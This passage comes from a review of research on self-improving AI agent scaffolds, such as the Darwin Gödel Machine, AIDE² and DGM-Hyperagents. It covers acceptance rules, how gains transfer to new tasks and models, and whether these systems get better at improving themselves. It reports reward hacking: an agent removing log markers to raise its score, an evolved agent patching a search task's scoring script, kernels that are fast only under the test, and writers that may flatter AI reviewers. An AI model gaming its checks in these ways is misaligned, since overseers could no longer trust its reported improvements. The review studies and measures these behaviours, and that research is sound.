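The rule with a shared error budget was so strict that, across all runs, one version accepted no changes and the other accepted three. TRUST accepted very few bad changes, but on average it also accepted only about 14% of the real improvements, compared with about 51% for the rule that accepts any higher score. TRUST still had the largest average gain. But accepting any higher score finished only 1.2 points behind on average and did better in two of the six combinations, so later improvements must have made up for most of the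 damage from the bad changes it accepted. TRUST's formal guarantee was also much weaker than its results. With the settings in these tests, it guaranteed only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes would lower performance by 10 points or more.

A strict rule for accepting changes matters most in a search that always edits its current best agent, because a bad change then affects every later agent. It matters less in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can return to an older agent. Fresh tests of the few agents it might submit at the end would help more.

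None of these rules protects against reward hacking. An agent that removes the markers from its log gets a higher score every time, so it would easily pass a statistical test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot fix a badly chosen objective.

### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to improve how agents are scored. Their system evolves agents that do a task, such as writing software, together with evaluators that judge the results. It divides the search into periods, and in each period one fixed evaluator scores all the task agents while the search develops possible replacements for that evaluator.

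At the end of a period, the system compares the evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as proofs that people have graded. A new evaluator takes over only if it does better on these. The system uses an estimate of each evaluator's accuracy near the bottom of the plausible range, so that an evaluator is less likely to win by luck. It then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they can't be compared with the new ones.

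For software, the evaluator is a code reviewer whose judgements supplement the benchmark's tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a similar search with fixed evaluation. All the evolved agents' scores on this test are multiples of 1/28, so the lead may be only two tasks out of 28. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%.

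The method is more useful where no automatic test exists, as in judging scientific papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human papers at similar rates and agreed with 80% of the known decisions. However, this correction assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, which nobody had checked.

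A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluation search. No human reviewers saw the papers, so the writer may have learned to please AI reviewers instead of doing better research. The best evolved prover of mathematical theorems may similarly have learned to please the grader used in its search. It averaged 4.33 out of 7 for its proofs, slightly above the 4.07 of a system that people had designed. Without that grader on the panel, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

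## Do the gains carry over to other tasks and models?

An evolved agent may be good only at the kind of task that the search used to select it. Researchers can test this by freezing the scaffold and giving it new tasks from the same benchmark, another benchmark, or another domain, such as weather forecasting instead of bug fixing. They can also run the scaffold with a different model. These tests are roughly in order of difficulty, and a single experiment may combine several. Testing on new tasks also removes most of the luck that inflates a winner's score during the search.

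### The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests

Zhang and colleagues tested two evolved agents this way. One came from the SWE-bench run, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other from the Polyglot run, where o3-mini solved the tasks.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
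| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The two tests on a different benchmark also seem to have used a different model, judging by the starting scores. On Polyglot, for example, the starting agent scores 14.2% with o3-mini but 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

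The SWE-bench agent gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, nearly as much as the 16.5 points gained by the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. The SWE-bench agent's main improvements, such as viewing part of a file and replacing an exact passage, are useful for almost any programming task. Its three attempts at every task may also have helped.

The Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, or nine tasks out of 200, and much of that could be luck. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain to general skill. The Polyglot improvements don't seem to generalize across models, although they conclude otherwise. With either Claude model (the last two rows of the table), the evolved agent solved only about three more of the 225 Polyglot tasks than the starting agent, so most of what the search found seems to have helped o3-mini in particular. The weak result on SWE-bench may therefore be due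 as much to the change of model as to the change of benchmark.

The SWE-bench agent gained 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than the 30 points it gained with the model used in the search. But the starting agent scored slightly lower with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the starting scaffold was probably limiting the newer model's performance. Much of the gain may have come from removing that limit.

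The researchers also ran a search using only Polyglot's Python tasks and tested the resulting agent on the other languages. It did worse on them than an agent evolved on all the languages, but much better than the starting agent or Aider. This is an easier test, since the tasks have the same format in every language.

### How AIDE² works

All of these tests involved programming tasks with a right answer. The agents in AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, instead receive a working program and try to improve it on a numerical objective, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning model. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues test whether a search can make such an agent better at research in general.

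AIDE² has one search inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly writes a new version of the program and sees its public score until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both model calls and running the programs. The agent then submits one version. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one so far. The rewritten agent replaces the previous best only if its grade is higher.

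The grade of an agent a is

g(a) = [r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + r_T(x_T)] / T,

where T is the number of tasks, x_t is the program the agent submits for task t, and r_t is that program's score on data the agent never sees. The system runs each task several times and averages the results. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected, over three runs, had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. Without hidden grading, the search might have accepted many of them. The fixed budget also prevents an agent from raising its grade simply by spending more.

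The tasks came from three areas: training machine-learning models, solving optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving the scaffolds of other agents. A trick that works in only one area raises the average only slightly, so this mixture favours general improvements.

The starting agent, AIDE₀, is a simplified version of an older Weco agent. It keeps a tree of programs and always works on the highest-scoring one. A commercial agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years ran the outer loop, using Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, which did at least as well on these tasks, at the same budgets, as the more expensive models tested.

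In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the first at step 2 and the last at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own commercial agent. In two other complete runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

### AIDE² on held-out benchmarks

The researchers then tested the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85 on four benchmarks not used in the search. In ALE-Bench, agents solve optimisation problems from programming contests. In MLE-Bench, they enter machine-learning competitions, and in FML-Bench, they improve existing research code. These three benchmarks resemble the tasks used in the search. The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, is in a new domain, where the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. Higher scores are better on all four, and the table gives one standard error after each score.

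| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ (start) | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Weco's human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both evolved agents beat AIDE₀ on every benchmark. AIDE₈₅ also beats the human-engineered agent by a wide margin on ALE-Bench, but it leads by only about one standard error on MLE-Bench and ties on FML-Bench. Even a tie is a good result for an eight-day search, because the human-engineered agent took two years to develop. However, the search was itself run by that agent.

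The weather result is the most interesting because the domain was new. Both evolved agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three runs. AIDE₀ and the human-engineered agent each found a comparable solution in at most one of three. The evolved agents were therefore more reliable at finding a solution that the others could sometimes find. But one task with three runs per agent is little evidence that the gains transfer to new domains in general.

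The later agent was not always better. AIDE₄₇ scored highest on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, and AIDE₈₅ scored highest on the other two. Srikanth and colleagues expected some such variation, because the search selects agents by their average performance over very different tasks. Most of the differences between the two agents are also too small to matter. ALE-Bench provides the only clear evidence that the agent kept improving after step 47.

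### What AIDE² changed

AIDE₀ tends to use nearly its whole budget refining one early draft. AIDE₈₅ writes drafts using five strategies, including a conservative one, an aggressive rewrite and one that combines several solutions. It treats the choice of strategy as a bandit problem, which means dividing trials between options whose rewards are unknown. In most steps, it chooses using UCB1, a standard rule that favours strategies that have scored well but gives a bonus to those with few trials. In the other 30% of steps, it picks a strategy at random, with better odds for those that have produced high scores. Every five steps, it also continues the best program so far under a different strategy, so it can change direction without losing its progress.

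The second large change was to shorten the prompts. AIDE₀ shows the model the code and output of every earlier program, so its prompts keep growing. AIDE₈₅ shows a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Under a fixed dollar budget, an agent with shorter prompts can take more steps. That saving should carry over to almost any long task, which may be why the gains did too. But the saving can't explain the gain on FML-Bench, where the researchers limited the number of steps instead of the cost.

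AIDE₈₅ also has a failure memory. It includes up to three recurring error messages in the prompts, but only if at least 15% of its programs have had bugs.

Some of the changes probably did little. One rule was meant to stop the agent from submitting a program that had scored well by luck, but it never changed which program the agent submitted, because it left the programs in the same order. The researchers don't know which parts of the agent explain its performance.

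AIDE₈₅ also patched the scoring script for a task used in the search. The script had crashed on every test case if any one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the system repaired this flaw instead of exploiting it. But the repair could also have raised the agent's score without improving its research, so the held-out benchmarks are better evidence of improvement than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778.

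### Less reward hacking

The researchers also measured how often the agents' solutions worked only on the test. They asked each agent to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and showed it how fast each kernel ran in isolation. They then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured its speed again. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half its speedup in the training program or crashed there.

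| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 55% |
| AIDE₄₇ | 39% |
| AIDE₈₅ | 32% |
| Weco's human-engineered agent | 39% |

The rate fell from 21 of the 38 combinations of kernel and training program to 12. That is probably a real improvement, but AIDE₈₅ leads the human-engineered agent by only three combinations. The definition also covers kernels that fail in the training program for innocent reasons, such as being tuned to data of a different size.

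The search did not reward this behaviour directly, and Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused it. One likely cause is that whenever AIDE₈₅ asks the model for code, it reminds the model that hidden data will determine the score and tells it to prefer robust solutions. Selecting agents by hidden scores would favour such an instruction.

### Scaffolds that help on only one benchmark

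Other searches have produced gains that largely disappeared on a second benchmark. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) presents AHE, a system that rewrites an agent's prompts, tools, memory and control code after studying its failures. Ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2 raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting scaffold raised the success rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, though it used 12% fewer tokens. There was also less room for improvement, because many of the remaining SWE-bench tasks have faulty tests.

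AHE's search used all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, so even its 7.3-point gain there was not measured on new tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) split the tasks, using 45 for the search, 10 to choose the best scaffold and the remaining 34 for testing. On the test tasks, AHE raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini, so the average change was about zero.

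Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the search had learned shortcuts for particular tasks. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the search found little of any kind. In a separate experiment, searching and testing on the same tasks, they found that AHE gained only 2.1 points. They ran it for five rounds instead of ten and switched off the part that looks for existing scaffolds elsewhere. With two runs of 34 tasks, one extra success changes a score by 1.5 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of two or three points.

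Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested separately whether gains carry over to new tasks from the same benchmark and to other benchmarks. They ran four existing search methods on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. The methods were Meta-Harness, AHE, TTHE and the system from *HarnessX* (2026). They then tested the resulting scaffolds on 40 new Harvey LAB tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work (JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents). RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, is their own method.

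| Scaffold | Harvey LAB, tasks used in the search | Harvey LAB, new tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All four existing methods gained about two points on the new legal tasks, so their gains did not come only from memorising the old ones. But on the other benchmarks, the best of them gained about one point, and two scored below the starting scaffold. The improvements seem mostly specific to Harvey LAB, with little carrying over to professional work in general.

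### Why strong agents are harder to improve

A change to a scaffold usually fixes some tasks and breaks others. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, show how the balance depends on the agent's starting success rate, p. Let r be the probability that the new scaffold succeeds where the old one failed, and q the probability that it fails where the old one succeeded. The change in the success rate is

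(1 − p)r − pq.

Suppose a change fixes a fraction r of the tasks an agent fails and breaks a fraction q of the tasks it solves. If the agent initially solves 20% of tasks, it fails four times as many as it solves, so the change helps overall if r is more than a quarter of q. If it initially solves 73.2%, r must be more than about 2.7 times q.

The second figure comes from an experiment with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Xia, Wang and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro and tested the result on DeepSWE. It gained 2.0 points on the tasks it had searched on but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE, falling from 73.2% to 69.0%. The new scaffold succeeded in 47% of the cases where the old one had failed, and failed in 23% of the cases where the old one had succeeded. Suppose the same two rates applied to an agent that started at 20%. It would gain 33 points:

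0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.33

The example exaggerates the effect of the changes, because even an unchanged agent, when run again, solves some tasks it failed the first time and fails some it solved. But it shows why a gain like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, from 20% to 50%, is weak evidence of how much a search could improve an agent that already solves most of its tasks.

In *HarnessX*, how much a model gained from search seems to depend more on its starting score than on its size. On ALFWorld, search raised a small Qwen model's success rate by 44 points from 53%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11 points. On another benchmark, where the Qwen model already scored 93.5%, it gained only 1.1 points while GPT-5.4 gained 14.5. These figures use the best round of each search, so luck probably inflates them.

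Search methods are also poor at predicting what their changes will break. In each round, AHE predicts which tasks its changes will fix and which they might break. About 34% of its predicted fixes came true, roughly five times the rate for random guesses, but only 12% of its predicted failures did, about twice the random rate.

### Keeping benchmark-specific changes out

RRSI tries to prevent overfitting by restricting which changes the search can propose and accept. To keep leaked answers from inflating the score, a language model reads the changed code before a new scaffold runs on any task. It rejects code that contains task names, answers or other material specific to the benchmark.

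The search allows fewer separate edits per proposal as it goes on, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. It records what it has tried to avoid repeating failed ideas. If it stalls, it must edit parts of the scaffold it hasn't yet changed. It also identifies parts that have stopped producing gains as candidates for deletion.

To allow for luck, the researchers first run the starting scaffold repeatedly and measure how much its score varies. A new scaffold may not fall below the best score so far by more than this amount. If its gain over the current scaffold is larger than this amount, it must also satisfy

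ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ΔS,

where ΔC is the relative increase in tokens, ΔS is the gain in score, and β₀ and β₁ are fixed. Suppose β₀ is 5% and β₁ is 4% per point. A scaffold that gains five points may then use up to 25% more tokens.

Xia, Han and colleagues tested these restrictions by removing them. The score on the tasks used in the search rose from 90.5 to 92.8, but the average on the three other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3, and token use rose by 57%. Removing only the restrictions on proposals lowered the average to 41.9, and removing only those on acceptance lowered it to 41.0, so both seem useful. Outside office work, RRSI raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 6.0 points and on SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, by 1.8. An engineering scaffold evolved on one benchmark of design problems also gained 4.3 points on another, where simulations and other automatic tests determine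 the score. That makes it unlikely that RRSI's gains come only from producing answers that AI judges favor.

RRSI did less well when researchers with a rival method tested it, raising the success rate by only 0.3 points in the DeepSWE experiment above. They may have tuned their own method more carefully, so this does not refute the earlier result, but it suggests that RRSI's benefits depend on the model and benchmark.

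TransHarness, the method that Xia, Wang and colleagues propose, adds advice to the scaffold that appears only in certain situations. It works in four steps:

1. A model compares a successful and a failed run of the same task and identifies the decision that made the difference.
2. It writes a trigger, which recognises similar situations, and advice to show the agent when the trigger fires.
3. The system replays recorded runs of other tasks. It rejects the trigger if it fires in nearly every pair of runs, or if it singles out successful runs more often than failed ones.
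4. Another model checks that the evidence supports the diagnosis and that the advice doesn't depend on the original task's solution.

The advice describes what the agent should check instead of giving a fixed correction. An early draft was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. But a good solution might leave an unrelated failure alone, so a reviewing model limited the advice to failures caused by the agent's own changes.

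This distinction had a large effect on DeepSWE results. TransHarness raised the success rate from 73.2% to 76.4%, but a version with the same triggers and fixed corrections lowered it to 65.5%. The number of tasks in the search also mattered. Scaffolds evolved on 25 or 50 tasks did worse than the starting scaffold, while those evolved on 75 and 100 tasks gained 1.2 and 3.2 points. Many of the searches described earlier used 60 tasks or fewer.

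The gain of 3.2 points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 8.8, so on its own it is weak evidence. The wider pattern is more convincing. The researchers tested three models on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, each with a simple scaffold and with one built by the model's developer. All 12 scores rose, by 3.5 points on average. The results are not independent, because they share tasks and models, but such a consistent pattern would be unlikely if the method had no effect. These results are also the best evidence so far that a search can improve a mature scaffold around a strong model.

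A simpler precaution is to search on several benchmarks at once. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every batch of tasks from five benchmarks in different domains and tests the result on five others. As with AIDE²'s three task areas, the search should reject a change that helps in one domain but hurts in the rest. But it may also discard a change that is very useful for one kind of work. A developer whose agent will only do legal work could reasonably prefer a scaffold that suits only Harvey LAB.

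### Other models

A scaffold would be much more useful if it still helped after the model it evolved with was replaced, since developers replace models every few months. AHE's scaffold, which evolved with GPT-5.4, also raised the Terminal-Bench 2 scores of three models from other companies: DeepSeek V4 Flash by 10.1 points, Qwen 3.6 Plus by 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by 5.1. All three started from lower scores than GPT-5.4. But the search had used the same 89 tasks, so the scaffold may have helped partly because it contained lessons about those tasks.

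Even changing the same model's reasoning level can reduce the gain. AHE's scaffold added 7.3 points with GPT-5.4 at the high reasoning level used in the search, but only 2.3 at the levels just above and below it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* attributes this partly to time and step limits that the search had fitted to the high level. When the model reasoned for longer, more of its attempts ran out of time. Luck may also have raised the 7.3-point figure, because it came from the best of ten rounds.

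*HarnessCompass* (2026) includes a stricter test, in which both the model and most of the tasks were new. Its search is limited to changes that don't depend on the task. A scaffold evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.2% to 73.6% on held-out tasks and from 68.0% to 76.0% on the tasks used in the search. The second gain is more than twice the first, so part of the benefit was specific to the search tasks even after the change of model.

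The best evidence on much stronger models comes from AIDE². Its search used only Gemini 3 Flash, but Srikanth and colleagues also ran AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ did better with all three models, partly because AIDE₀'s growing prompts exceeded a model's length limit and ended 48 of its runs early. On MLE-Bench, the gains were smaller, and with Claude Fable 5 the two agents were within one standard error of each other. A strong model may already do some of what the evolved scaffold adds.

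Both of those benchmarks resemble the tasks in AIDE²'s search. The weather test was in a new domain, but it used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so none of these experiments combined a new domain with one of the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues' model tests stopped at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they don't show whether the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents would help a current model. All the tests used benchmarks with automatic scoring or AI judges. None measured whether an evolved scaffold helps programmers with their own projects, where requests are often vague and nobody has written tests in advance.

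## Does the system get better at improving itself?

An evolved agent can do better on new tasks, and even with new models, without being any better at improving agents. A benchmark score measures how well an agent solves tasks. Its ability to improve agents is how much better it can make itself or another agent in a given number of attempts, and progress could accelerate only if this ability grows.

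Suppose each round of a search raises an agent's score by one point on average. The score then rises by 20 points every 20 rounds, so progress is steady even though the agent rewrites itself. If each round also makes the agent 10% better at finding improvements, the gains are 1 point, 1.1 points, 1.21 points and so on, for a total of 57 points after 20 rounds. In practice, the easy improvements run out, which slows the search. Progress speeds up only if the agent gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find.

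Ren and colleagues trace this hope to I. J. Good, who in 1966 described an "intelligence explosion" that could follow once machines design more capable successors. They also describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that stored its problem-solving rules as code and could rewrite and test them. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules, so EURISKO is poor evidence that a program can direct its own improvement.

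A rising score is also poor evidence that the system is getting better at improving itself, because selection alone can raise the score, as the simulations of the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs showed. A more direct test is to have an old agent and a new one each improve the same starting agent, with the same number of attempts, and compare the results.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had a language model rewrite the program that was calling it. Their starting program, the seed improver, takes another program and a scoring function, asks the model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. The seed improver can also work on its own code, but this requires a way to score improvers. The researchers used the average score of the programs that an improver produces:

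û(I) = average over all tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

Here I is the improver, L is the language model, s is a task's starting program, and u is that task's scoring function. In each round, the current improver rewrites itself to raise û. The language model's weights never change.

The main task was to find a hidden rule that labels a string of ten bits according to whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. A program sees labelled examples, a few of them with the wrong label, and must predict the correct labels of new strings.

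With GPT-4, the improver started at 61%, and its average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it started higher, at 65%, but got worse on average, and only 12% of 25 runs improved by 3% or more. With Mixtral, an open-weight model, it also got worse, though more gradually.

GPT-3.5's mistakes help explain the difference. It sometimes proposed an improver that replaced random pieces of text in a few lines of a program. These replacements did little harm to the short programs for the task, but they could ruin the improver's own, longer code.

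Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers that GPT-4 produced after four rounds and tried it on five other tasks, and it beat the seed improver on all of them. On random 3-SAT problems, where a program looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. On assigning facilities to locations, it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. During self-improvement, the model saw the improver's code but not the original task, so it could not easily tailor the improver to that task.

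These results show that GPT-4 could write a better program for improving other programs, but not that this program was also better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues point out that the second doesn't necessarily follow from the first.

### Making the meta agent editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed prompt to propose new features, and its design depends on better coding leading to better self-modification. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed both restrictions in DGM-Hyperagents. A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task agent and a meta agent, and the meta agent can edit the whole program, including its own code.

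The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent calls a model once and returns the answer. Its meta agent receives the location of the code, the results of earlier agents, the number of remaining rounds, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. It has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The archive and the choice of parents work much as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

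The researchers ran each method five times in each of these settings:

- **Programming:** The agent solves Polyglot tasks.
- **Paper review:** The agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a leading conference accepted it.
- **Robotics:** The agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's movements. A simulated four-legged robot then learns by trial and error to raise that score. During the search, the robot has to walk forward. In the final test, it has to raise its body as high as possible.

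A fourth domain, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, served only to test whether the ability to improve agents carried over.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the new system's median score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of 18.3 points. The original Darwin Gödel Machine gained 16.5 points with the same models and number of rounds. The new system therefore did about as well without the hand-written advice on building coding agents.

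The other two domains were paper review and robotics. Each search covered both and lasted 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% intervals in brackets. Because there were only five runs, these intervals stretch from the lowest score to the highest.

| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
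| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

In both domains, every run of DGM-Hyperagents beat every run of the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive, and every run of the original Darwin Gödel Machine. If two methods were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that all five runs of the first would beat all five runs of the second. This is much stronger evidence than the single SWE-bench run behind the original claim for self-modification. But DGM-Hyperagents' lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant.

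The agents learned less about judging papers than their paper-review scores suggest. The starting agent scored 0.0 because it did not answer in the required format. One evolved agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so a reviewer with no judgement could score about 50% just by using the right format. The runs with a fixed meta agent never got above 13%, which suggests that they failed mainly on the format.

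The robotics result is more informative because the starting agent sometimes produced a usable reward function. DGM-Hyperagents almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, whereas the customised Darwin Gödel Machine often found rewards that only made it stand tall. But the format problem may have affected robotics too, because an agent that got none of its first ten paper reviews right was not given the full robotics tests either. The search could therefore have overlooked an agent that wrote good reward functions.

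### What the meta agents learned

Some evolved meta agents began to keep records of their own search. One wrote code that stored every agent's score and compared recent averages with older ones. Another kept notes on what had worked and why. According to its notes, agent 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many, while agent 66 accepted too many (94%) and judged only 52% correctly. The meta agent then gave the reviewer explicit reasons for rejection and told it to reject borderline papers.

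Another meta agent adjusted its plans to the remaining budget. With more than five rounds left, it planned fundamental changes, and near the end it planned bug fixes and small adjustments. Strategies like these could be useful in any domain, unlike a better checklist for reviewing papers.

### Testing the ability to improve agents

To measure this ability separately, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues defined a quantity called imp@50. A meta agent produces 50 variants, beginning with a given task agent and building on earlier variants. Throughout the test, the meta agent itself stays the same. Then

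imp@50 = test score of the best variant − test score of the starting task agent.

A separate validation set determines which variant is best, so the choice does not depend on the test score.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robotics and gave it the new task of producing mathematics graders. They chose hyperagents by how much their descendants had improved on them, rather than by their own scores. For each candidate with at least three descendants, they averaged these improvements, counting 60% of a child's gain, 36% of a grandchild's, and so on. This favours agents whose descendants improve quickly.

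The transferred hyperagents had a median imp@50 of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the initial hyperagent. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine also scored 0.0. To find out which part of the hyperagent mattered, the researchers transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately, each time resetting the other to its initial code.

| Part transferred | imp@50 in each of the five runs | Median |
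|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. This is the clearest evidence so far that a search can produce an agent better at improving other agents, including in a domain it has not worked on before.

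It is less clear how much better the system gets at improving itself, because the starting mathematics grader also scored 0.0 for using the wrong output format. ProofAutoGrader, a hand-written grader, scored 0.670 on the same test, about the same as the evolved graders, so the model could probably grade quite well once it used the right format. Much of the 0.63 may therefore come from fixing the format, which the initial meta agent mostly failed to do in 50 attempts. An imp@50 test that started from a working grader would be more informative.

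The researchers did run one search that started from a working grader, ProofAutoGrader, combined with a transferred meta agent. After 200 rounds, the test score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700. On the whole benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct and almost correct solutions, but slightly worse at recognising fully correct ones. The researchers did not run a similar search with the initial meta agent, so these results do not show that the transferred one caused the improvement.

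The measure also counts variants rather than computation. An evolved meta agent may make more model calls per variant, up to a time limit, so part of its advantage may come from using more computation.

### Does the advantage last?

If gains in the ability to improve agents compound, an early advantage should grow over time. The researchers tested this by running the full system on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time letting the meta agents change too. Searches that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that began with the initial hyperagent. The difference, three solutions out of 100, is not statistically significant.

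The transferred hyperagents made faster progress early on, but the others nearly caught up. That looks more like a head start than accelerating progress. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that gains are harder to achieve at high scores, so a small difference may be meaningful. A limited benchmark might fail to show a real difference in ability, but then its scores would not be evidence of that difference. The researchers themselves conclude that their experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

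### AIDE²'s ignition test

Weco's human-engineered agent did all the editing in AIDE²'s main run, so the rise in the research agent's grade doesn't measure whether that agent had become better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately by putting an evolved agent in charge of the search. They call this the ignition test because they expect progress to accelerate only if the new agent runs the search better than the agent that discovered it.

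The researchers compared AIDE₄₇, the best agent after 50 steps of the main run, with the human-engineered agent. Each ran three 50-step searches, all starting by editing AIDE₄₇. The final grades averaged 0.780 for AIDE₄₇'s searches and 0.782 for the human-engineered agent's. AIDE₄₇'s searches came close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent's, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to show that AIDE₄₇ was faster.

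The test is inconclusive, and it may also have been unable to detect a small difference in how well the two agents improve agents. The main run had finished at 0.778, almost the same level as both sets of searches, so further improvements may have been hard for either agent to find.

AIDE₄₇ at least did the job with no obvious loss of quality. The search had partly selected for this skill, because one of its three kinds of task was improving other agents' scaffolds.

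A clearer answer would require doing more runs and testing every final agent on held-out benchmarks, which Srikanth and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive.

### Revising the search while it runs

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-modification to a search for one good program. The agent generates candidate programs in batches. Between batches, it can change how it chooses parents, the instructions it gives the models that write candidates, which candidates it keeps, and how it diagnoses failures. The candidates and their history carry over when it makes these changes. It can also undo a change, and did so on 12 of the 21 tasks.

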